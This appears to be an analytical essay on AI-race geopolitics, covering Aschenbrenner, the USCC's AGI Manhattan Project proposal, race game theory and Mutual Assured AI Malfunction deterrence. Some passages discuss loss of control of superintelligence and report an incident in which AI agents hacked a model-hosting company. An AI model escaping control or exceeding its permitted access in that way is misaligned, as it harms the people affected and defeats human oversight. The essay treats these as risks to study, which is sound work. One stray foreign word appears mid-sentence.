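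Aschenbrenner and Amodei both claim that primacy is better than the alternatives. Aschenbrenner described a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies as the main hope, and perhaps the only one. Abiri quotes Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he argued that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". C.K. summarizes AGI realism as the view that winning the race is "the only way to guarantee international security in the long run". "Only way" is a fair summary of Aschenbrenner's view, but "guarantee" overstates it, because he described a lead as a hope.

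Forum readers had a similar dispute over *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that accuses Aschenbrenner of favoring national security over the security of humanity. One reader objected that he wants American leadership *in order to* protect humanity's future. The reader added that the essay treats the issue as a choice between narratives, when Aschenbrenner was describing each side's incentive to break a treaty.

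The author admitted missing Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but replied that a national-security race has the same effects even when its supporters mean to protect everyone. That seems right, since Chinese officials have to respond to American capabilities and can't rely on American motives. But this argument shows that the policy is dangerous, not that its supporters are confused.

Critics of racing have a better reply on treaties. Even if a treaty would be unstable, racing isn't necessarily the best option, because governments could also regulate AI through ordinary politics, or treat it as a danger to humanity without signing an agreement to stop. Defenders of racing answer that critics must still show that racing is more dangerous on balance, since cooperation has its own risks, such as the spread of dangerous AI to more countries and lasting authoritarian rule. Critics cite earlier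 cases in which governments put national security first and failed to contain a threat to humanity. Those cases count against racing, but they don't show that any of the alternatives would have worked.

In one part of his argument, Aschenbrenner does conflate American security with international security. He treats Chinese dominance as a danger in itself, but American dominance as a danger mainly if Americans are careless. His position depends on the American government staying democratic and restrained while holding more power than any government in history. C.K. points out that democracies can backslide and commit serious abuses, and *Against Aschenbrenner* questions whether American security agencies have a good record of protecting pluralism.

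Aschenbrenner trusts free societies to correct their mistakes, but this ability gives foreigners little protection because they don't vote in American elections. To conclude that American safety means everyone's safety, he has to assume that Americans would use their power well abroad, and his argument for democracy doesn't establish that.

### The case for a leading power

The best academic support for American primacy is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the international order is most stable when one dominant state maintains it. The economist Charles Kindleberger, an early proponent, argued that the Great Depression was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A dominant state gains so much from order that it may maintain that order even when others contribute little.

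With a comfortable lead in AI, the United States could similarly share safety research and pay for inspections. C.K. accepts part of the theory, since he says that a hegemon must provide services to others. But he doubts that the United States would provide them if it closed its economy and turned away from the world to win the race.

Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear nonproliferation regime as evidence, calling it "the only path that's been shown to work". It has largely worked, since most countries able to build nuclear weapons have not done so. But the United States drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads, rather than imposing it on a defeated rival. They cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The precedent supports cooperation between rivals at least as well as it supports primacy. C.K. also thinks luck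 helped the world survive the Cold War's near misses, so he would not want to repeat that period.

The third tenet of AGI realism provides another defence, since someone who thinks AI endangers everyone may still want a clear leader with time to be careful. C.K.'s objections don't refute this, but they do point to a drawback of such a lead. If China responds by cutting its own safety work, some of the danger moves from American laboratories to Chinese ones, and a careful leader would need to persuade its rival to be careful too.

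A reader of C.K.'s essay pressed him on the possibility of an enormous lead. If superintelligence gave one side the equivalent of centuries of technological progress, the reader saw no way to plan for it without also trying to be first. C.K. conceded that AI would decide wars much sooner than he expected if three conditions held:

- AGI quickly led to superintelligence.
- Armed forces quickly put it to use.
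- Expanding their attacking power cost very little.

He thought it would be at least a couple of years before the last held, since drones and secure data centres would still be expensive. If all three held, he thought war would be unavoidable without strong norms against using such power.

Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* more completely rejects the "entente" strategy, Amodei's name for keeping the United States and its allies ahead in AI. Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American national-security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If he is right, the race would not make even the United States secure, so it hardly matters whether American security is good for other countries.

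C.K. does not go that far. He wants liberal democracies to have the most influence over AI, and he accepts export controls alongside cooperation with China. He would add many smaller measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, verifying the purpose of large training runs, and keeping communication channels open for crises. In practice, he therefore disagrees with Amodei partly about how large a lead to seek and how openly to describe it as a bid for dominance.

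C.K. admits that norms may take too long to form and that he isn't certain what should replace AGI realism. When a reader asked whether it was already too late to change the politics, he said it might be, and suggested work to keep any conflict from becoming nuclear. His objections refute the claim that American primacy would be enough. He also identifies drawbacks that Aschenbrenner left out, but he doesn't show that primacy is worse than the alternatives, because the slower measures he prefers might not be ready in time.

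### When leadership stands in for security

Abiri, a law professor, says that policymakers "conflate AI leadership with national security", which makes almost any rule that might slow American companies look unpatriotic. He asks whether technological leadership pursued without safeguards would protect even the United States, a separate question from C.K.'s about whether American dominance would protect the world.

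Abiri calls the policy he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than oversight would by removing risks, so a country should win first and write the rules later. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should beat China by outracing it in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it never became law. OpenAI and Google, which both stood to save money if state rules were overridden, also lobbied the government that year. OpenAI said that state rules might undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them.

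Most of these statements present leadership as a *means* to security, so they don't literally equate the two. Some documents also combine the pursuit of leadership with oversight. Anthropic's 2025 submission, for example, supported American "dominance" and asked the government to develop the capacity to test powerful models quickly. Abiri's charge is fair where officials treat speed as decisive. A senator who opposes a rule because it slows American companies still needs to explain whether the rule would have prevented something worse than the delay.

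Abiri argues that giving up rules to move faster makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules cause serious delay, and arriving first adds more to security than unregulated AI takes away. He rejects all three premises.

He measures the American lead with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although private investment in American AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's. These figures are now old, and chatbot users' preferences are a poor guide to military value. Gaps on a fixed test also tend to shrink as both sides approach the maximum score, which may partly explain why the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year.

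Abiri's evidence that rules need not cause much delay comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that tested new products in a regulator's supervised trial, or "sandbox", won approval 40 percent faster than usual. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks over 50 billion dollars a year. The examples show that good regulation causes less delay than bad regulation, but not that it causes none. A ten-month review would use up the whole lead that Amodei thought American models had over DeepSeek-V3.

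Abiri can answer that a lead this short isn't worth much. China also regulates AI while trying to catch up. Its 2023 rules dropped a plan for blanket licensing but kept security assessments, and Baidu waited about six months for clearance for its chatbot. So an American company that submits to testing may be competing against companies that are tested too.

The last premise matters most, because even a short lead might be worth having if it prevented a disaster. Abiri argues that deregulation would help propagandists and hackers now, make biological weapons easier to build within a few years, and eventually leave countries with AI that nobody can control. Some reply that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri answers that developers would lose control of an unprotected model almost at once, because a dictatorship could steal and alter it. This is a good argument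 for strict security at the laboratories but a weaker one against racing, since a well-guarded laboratory could still be first.

Another reply to Abiri is that researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe only by working on it, so rules that delay it would delay safety research too. Abiri points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on containment rules and then resumed work. Asilomar shows that research can continue under safeguards. But many supporters of racing believe that a rival who ignored rules on AI would gain a decisive military advantage, and the biologists did not believe this about recombinant DNA.

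Domestic rules also can't stop dangerous AI from arriving from abroad, which is one reason Abiri calls for international coordination. Such rules can reduce the chance that the danger starts at home, and a government that wants to keep its lead has its own reasons to stop companies from leaking or losing control of their models. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security and was willing to give up part of the lead for safety, so Abiri's charge fits him poorly, though it does fit officials who adopted his second tenet, that America must lead, without the third.

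## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The USCC is an official body that advises Congress on relations with China. In the letter that opens its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the Commission cites its mandate to report on how economic ties with China affect American national security. It therefore approached AGI as a matter of American security, with China as the rival.

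*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the USCC's annual report, recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress would provide money and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first.

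The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. The difference matters because the case for a decisive advantage is much stronger for superintelligence than for AI that only matches people.

The Commission reasoned that whichever country led in technologies with a first-mover advantage would shift the balance of power. It found that the United States led in AI models and computing power, and that the United States and its partners led in advanced chips. It also found that China was investing heavily, including in unmanned weapons and military decision-making, but with "mixed success". These findings are good evidence of a broad rivalry in AI. However, none of them concerns AGI or a Chinese programme to build it, so they don't show that China was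 racing to build it.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, explained his reasoning in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. The worry had some basis, since DeepSeek's models had just surprised many people. But no evidence of Chinese weakness could count against such an assumption, so it would justify a crash programme in any year.

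The interviewer also asked Kuiken about loss of control. He replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and that the country would have to confront risks along the way. His answer mostly addressed which government should have AGI rather than whether people could control it. His colleague Randall Schriver said that complacency while China surged ahead would worry him more than light regulation.

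### What the government took up

The Commission can only advise. A few weeks after its proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that the Commission's view was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

The White House published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Like the Commission, the White House sees AI as a contest that the United States must win. But its plan relies on private companies instead of one large government programme, and it doesn't make AGI the goal. The plan tries to help companies by removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and promoting exports of American AI. It also encourages developers to release open models, whereas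 the Manhattan Project kept its results secret. And it calls for research on controlling AI and tests of the most advanced models, neither of which is in the Commission's recommendation.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He told the Department of Energy to bring together government supercomputers and scientific data and train AI that would speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. This is closer in form to the Commission's idea because the government leads it, but the goal is different. The Genesis Mission could succeed by producing better science even if another country built AGI first. An executive order also can't appropriate money, which is why the Commission had gone to Congress.

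The language of a race has caught on in Washington much more than the programme the Commission designed. By September 2026 Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). But his government had also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington was not racing consistently.

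### How a race could endanger the country that starts it

C.K. asked whether an American victory would make other countries safer, while Katzke and Futerman ask whether the race would make even the United States safer. They accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Then they work out what those states would do. If their reasoning is sound, people who believe the usual case for a race have the most reason to fear one.

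Katzke and Futerman's argument is about superintelligence. They think AI would be decisive only if it improved military power very suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrents. A state might instead benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through the economy, in which case being first would matter less and rivals could keep up. So if the Commission meant AGI in the ordinary sense, Katzke and Futerman give it a reason to think the race is unnecessary, and their warnings of disaster apply less.

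Consider how an American project would look from Beijing. China relies on its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed that the project would soon take this ability away, they could attack while they still had it or accept being at America's mercy. Katzke and Futerman think they might choose a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, and hope that Washington would not answer with nuclear ones. (The authors of *Superintelligence Strategy* later proposed using this threat of sabotage as a deterrent.)

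Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to beat it. The United States might keep the project secret, but the data centres, power supply and movements of researchers would be hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but in that case the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to be careful. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because stopping Chinese spies from stealing the results and erasing the lead would give China more reason to attack.

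The argument's logic is stronger than its evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting, but the players did not face the consequences of a real war. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they are less sure that anyone would attack. They argue that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and they find it hard to imagine either government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think the risk of an attack would rise if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, and the United States has risked nuclear war before, over Cuba in 1962.

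They also worry about an unplanned war. AI power is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker state might automate more of its nuclear decisions because it feared having no time to respond. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. These dangers don't depend on AI being able to disarm a nuclear power, so they remain despite Fearon's doubts about disarmament.

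Rendall and colleagues include the possibility that the United States loses the race in their "triple risk", alongside war and loss of control. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. The Commission's findings suggest that the United States would begin with an advantage, so supporters of a race could reasonably think the odds are good. But if China would not otherwise have raced, the United States would be risking a loss unnecessarily.

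### Losing control of the winner's prize

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. AI that could overwhelm any rival's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner's, so losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Loss of control also becomes more likely. A lead is decisive only if AI improves faster than rivals can follow, and at that speed the methods that controlled one system may fail on a far more capable successor. Developers in a race would have little time to find new methods and good reason to spend their resources elsewhere.

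Anyone who believes in decisive advantage will find the point about severity hard to reject. The point about likelihood is easier to dispute because it depends on how quickly the leader pulls away. Katzke and Futerman concede that this might happen gradually, which would leave more time for safety work. They think a gradual lead is less likely because rivals would see it coming and could steal the technology or attack.

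Rendall and colleagues argue that AI already breaks rules meant to constrain it. They cite reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a leading American laboratory can fail to contain its own systems. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents could not stop people from investigating them afterwards.

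A race also gives influence to the least careful developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is old and doesn't show how many of those groups could compete today. But if one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone, the risk depends more on the least careful developer than on the average level of care.

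Katzke and Futerman say that even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI, it could still lose its democracy. The company, project leader or agency that controlled the system would have the same kind of advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. A superintelligent system would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can, so somebody would have to decide which principles override its operators' instructions. In a race, a few people would make that decision quickly and in secret.

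A supporter of the project might accept this risk as smaller than the risk of Chinese rule. The comparison is fair, but it requires an estimate of both dangers, and Kuiken's preference for American democracy assumes that American democracy would survive. The Commission proposed contracts with companies and left the details to the executive branch. It did not specify in its recommendation who would control AGI once the programme had "acquired" it, or how Congress and the courts could restrain those in control.

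### When does racing pay?

Even a race this dangerous may be hard to avoid if it is a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race has this structure.

In the basic model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Whatever they choose, one of them is certain to build AGI.

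- The country that builds it first receives *A*. The other receives a benefit *B* from adopting AGI later.
- If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.
- If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war between great powers or loss of control.

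Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. A country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. With invented values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the left side is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2.4. Above that, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as those of a trust dilemma. So despite the report's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize is large compared with the risk.

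In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because it incurs *c* either way and accelerating improves its chance of being first. This result depends on a second racer adding no danger, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. They also assume that both governments have the same information and agree on the benefits and risks.

In a further version, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. As in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can punish a rival that cheats, but only until AGI ends the game. Cooperation is easiest to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. When the prize outweighs the risk, the belief that AGI is close itself encourages racing, because a government that expects AGI next year has little future cooperation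 to lose. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### An illustrative game

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the role of the risk estimate. Two states can each race or hold back. A state that wins alone gets 10, and one that is beaten gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 5 on average, because either may win. If either state causes a catastrophe, both get −20 instead.

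In this game, unlike in the RAND model, catastrophe is more likely with two racers than with one. The chance is 5 percent with one racer and 10 percent with two in the low-risk case, and 20 and 30 percent in the high-risk case. A state that races alone in the low-risk case expects a payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. The table gives one state's expected payoff for each outcome.

| Outcome | Low risk (5% or 10%) | High risk (20% or 30%) |
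|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| We race, they hold back | 8.5 | 4 |
| Both race | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| We hold back, they race | −1 | −4 |

When the risk of catastrophe is low, a government does better by racing whether its rival holds back (8.5 against 6) or races (2.5 against −1), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high, a government does better by holding back if its rival does too (6 against 4), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (−2.5 against −4), so the game is a trust dilemma. Only the chance of catastrophe differs between the two columns; the governments' values, including how selfish they are, stay the same.

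With these payoffs, a state that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same if racing alone carried more than about a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. Because it can't be sure, its choice also depends on how much it trusts its rival. In the high-risk column, holding back is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is at least 43 percent likely to hold back too. If the risk when both race were 40 percent instead of 30, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, and the dilemma would disappear.

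Governments may also disagree about the risk. If one believes the low figures and the other believes the high ones, the first will race regardless of what the other does. The второй government can predict this, and its best response is to race too, although it expects a disaster. This is a weakness in Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that rational states face a trust dilemma. Two rational governments can read the same uncertain evidence about loss of control and estimate the risk differently, and one low estimate is enough to start a race.

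The dispute over a Manhattan Project for AGI therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is and whether China can be trusted. Kuiken's answer to *Axios* addressed neither question. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely can consistently support the race, and their critics have to persuade them that the risk is higher. Those who already think the risk is high still need some reason to expect restraint from China.

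### How urgency changes the acceptable risk

The game treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but that chance depends partly on how much risk a government is willing to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is leading governments to accept more risk in military systems. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, and regard both the arms race and the talk of existential risk as poorly founded. They are concerned about the use of today's general-purpose models in weapons and in systems that advise commanders.

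Khlaaf and Myers West compare these AI models with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped create modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

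The low-risk column of the game looks less reassuring when compared with Starr's limit. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the 5 percent chance were spread evenly over ten years, each person's annual risk of death would be 0.5 percent, 50 times his limit. A government could find it rational to race at a level of risk that no regulator would allow in a power station. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might tolerate even a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

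Lower standards could also deprive the United States of the advantage it wants. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that unreliable models would lead commanders into mistakes and give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit. This objection doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it applies to what armed forces buy now. A military planner could reply that waiting is dangerous too, since soldiers may die for lack of a system that is imperfect but better than what they have. The planner would need to test a particular model to find out whether that is true of it, because the possibility that China is building a similar model isn't evidence that the American one works.

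### Could either side check?

People who accept the high estimate may still favor racing because they think restraint can't be verified. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes one of them, who calls compliance with any treaty "near-impossible to enforce" and says the race has "no pause button". If this is right, holding back risks the worst outcome in the table. Aschenbrenner objected to an early treaty on similar grounds.

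Katzke and Futerman reply that imperfect verification can work if it makes each side confident enough that the other is complying. In their example of a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance (one in nine) that its rival will, compared with 43 percent in the illustrative game above. Their optimism about imperfect checks therefore comes largely from their assumption that a race is much worse than restraint.

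They also give an example in which a government races. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the same government would hold back, even though it would still be far from certain that China wasn't building one.

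States often reject arms control because the inspections that would prove compliance would also expose military secrets. This problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail for this reason. They think a ban on superintelligence alone could work, because building it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy would depend on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

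A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing. If companies train commercial models in equally large centres, inspectors must distinguish an ordinary model from the beginnings of superintelligence, and even the developers might not know how to tell them apart. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

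Some kinds of restraint are also harder to verify than others. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means not building superintelligence. In the RAND model, both countries keep working towards AGI, but slowly enough to leave room for safety. Inspectors might notice a forbidden data centre, but they would find it much harder to prove that a rival's engineers had skipped some tests. Abraham and colleagues consider reliable ways to verify commitments essential even when the risks give both sides a reason to cooperate.

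The racers' reply is therefore a strong objection to a promise to develop AGI carefully, but a weaker one to a limit on very large training projects, at least while those projects need enough hardware to be noticed. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating on a limit early enough for the other side to respond. If the last stage of development took only months, they would have to look for the preparations, because discovering the finished system would be too late.

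Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learns how to make AI safer could share the method with its rivals without a treaty or verification. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such methods wouldn't stop a race, and a rival might use what it learned to build powerful AI sooner. But a government could do it even in the prisoner's dilemma, where it has no reason to trust the other side, because each state is safer if the other's superintelligence stays under control.

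## "Superintelligence Strategy" and deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. But they expect an American Manhattan Project for AGI to provoke hostile countermeasures, because no great power would wait for a rival to gain that control. Katzke and Futerman treated the danger of sabotage as a reason not to start a race, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making sabotage a standing threat that stops anyone from starting one. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

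A government could accept this case for restraint on national-security grounds alone, without trusting China or caring about humanity. It would hold back because it feared that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened them.

### From spying to strikes

MAIM begins with espionage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that intelligence agencies need little reason to watch rival AI projects. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories also guard their secrets poorly.

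A state watching its rival then has to decide whether the rival is making a bid for dominance. Ordinary progress in AI doesn't count as one. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors entirely by themselves. A recursion could set off the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expected and make a short lead decisive. The developer might also lose control of the result, because humans would supervise very little of the work, so even its allies have a reason to object.

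If the rival carries on, the state escalates in steps. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes these steps in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) as covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the threatening state show that it is serious.

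A government that expected all this would have little reason to begin. In the games described earlier, MAIM should remove the reward for racing while the other side holds back, because the other side would disrupt the racer's project before it finished. Both countries could still develop AI in ways that don't alarm anyone.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works differently, because the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone and can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts show that states are willing to attack a dangerous programme, but they are weaker evidence on whether mutual threats would be stable, since Iran had no nuclear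 weapons to retaliate with.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will behave this way and also recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Someone could believe that China would sabotage an American project and still want the United States to prevent the sabotage.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

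Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. An AI system with a virologist's expertise could help a few people create a new pathogen, and no great power would be safe from it. The third is competitiveness. For example, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the United States secure its supply of drones and make more advanced chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan wouldn't cut off its access to chips.

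| Part of the strategy | Premises from the asset framing | Premises from the shared-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Sole control of superintelligence would let one state dominate its rivals | An intelligence recursion could escape everyone's control |
| Nonproliferation | Advanced chips and model weights are sources of power worth guarding | Terrorists with dangerous AI threaten rival great powers alike |
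| Competitiveness | Economic and military strength will depend on AI | Almost none |

*Superintelligence Strategy* still treats advanced AI as a national-security asset. It argues that the United States should stay strong in AI but not seek a monopoly on superintelligence. The emphasis also depends on the audience. The TIME article presenting the idea to general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, opens by describing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a "wake-up call" for American leadership, which an official in Beijing could reasonably read as a call to race.

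Two parts of the strategy also conflict. Nonproliferation calls for strong security around the best models, while deterrence requires rivals to be able to monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might advise laboratories against adopting the highest level of computer security. But a laboratory can't easily remain open to Chinese intelligence while keeping criminals out. Agreed inspections could ease the conflict by showing a rival what it needs to know without letting anyone copy the model.

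### Can rivals see the line?

Abecassis accepts that states will respond if a rival tries to build superintelligence, but he doubts that MAIM would deter anyone. He tests it against seven conditions. Three concern the red line, which is the act that triggers a response. Nobody can do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and others can monitor it and communicate it clearly. The next two are that the side making the threat is able and willing to carry it out. The last two are that the threatened penalty outweighs the gain and that the target responds to penalties at all.

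He thinks the red line is the weakest part. A fully automated research programme is about the last thing a rival could react to before superintelligence, so a slow response would fail. Developers may also approach the line gradually, since each new model speeds up researchers a little more and no single step clearly justifies an attack. They can get closer without aiming at automated research, because a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they didn't foresee. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance how close they were to the line.

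MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would already need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Jason Ross Arnold raises a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

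Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They concede that "AGI" would be too vague a line, but deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. States could refine the lines through regular talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first small act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

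The cyberattack example works because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. An intelligence recursion has no such visible effect, so a rival might not know there was anything to respond to. Sabotage meant as a warning is also risky, because the target may mistake it for the start of a war. The reply therefore deals with the demand for precise lines better than with the problem of detecting when they are crossed.

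Abecassis would draw the lines much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, but restricting them would require states to give up some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. They still disagree with Abecassis about the goal, since he wants to forestall advanced AI altogether and they want to deter only the most destabilizing ways of developing it.

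### Would sabotage be enough?

A visible line achieves little if the attack meant to enforce it fails. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney observe that a state can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or put it underground, whereas nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate its target. Abecassis adds that developers who notice interference can return to a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other's projects while both kept advancing more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

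Defenders of MAIM think delay may be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, and that protecting a project against attack diverts money and time from research. One defender, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts even the theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. On this view, the saboteur only has to keep its rival from pulling away, though it may have to do so again with every new project.

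Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. If the two losses are the same, the state might as well pursue the programme.

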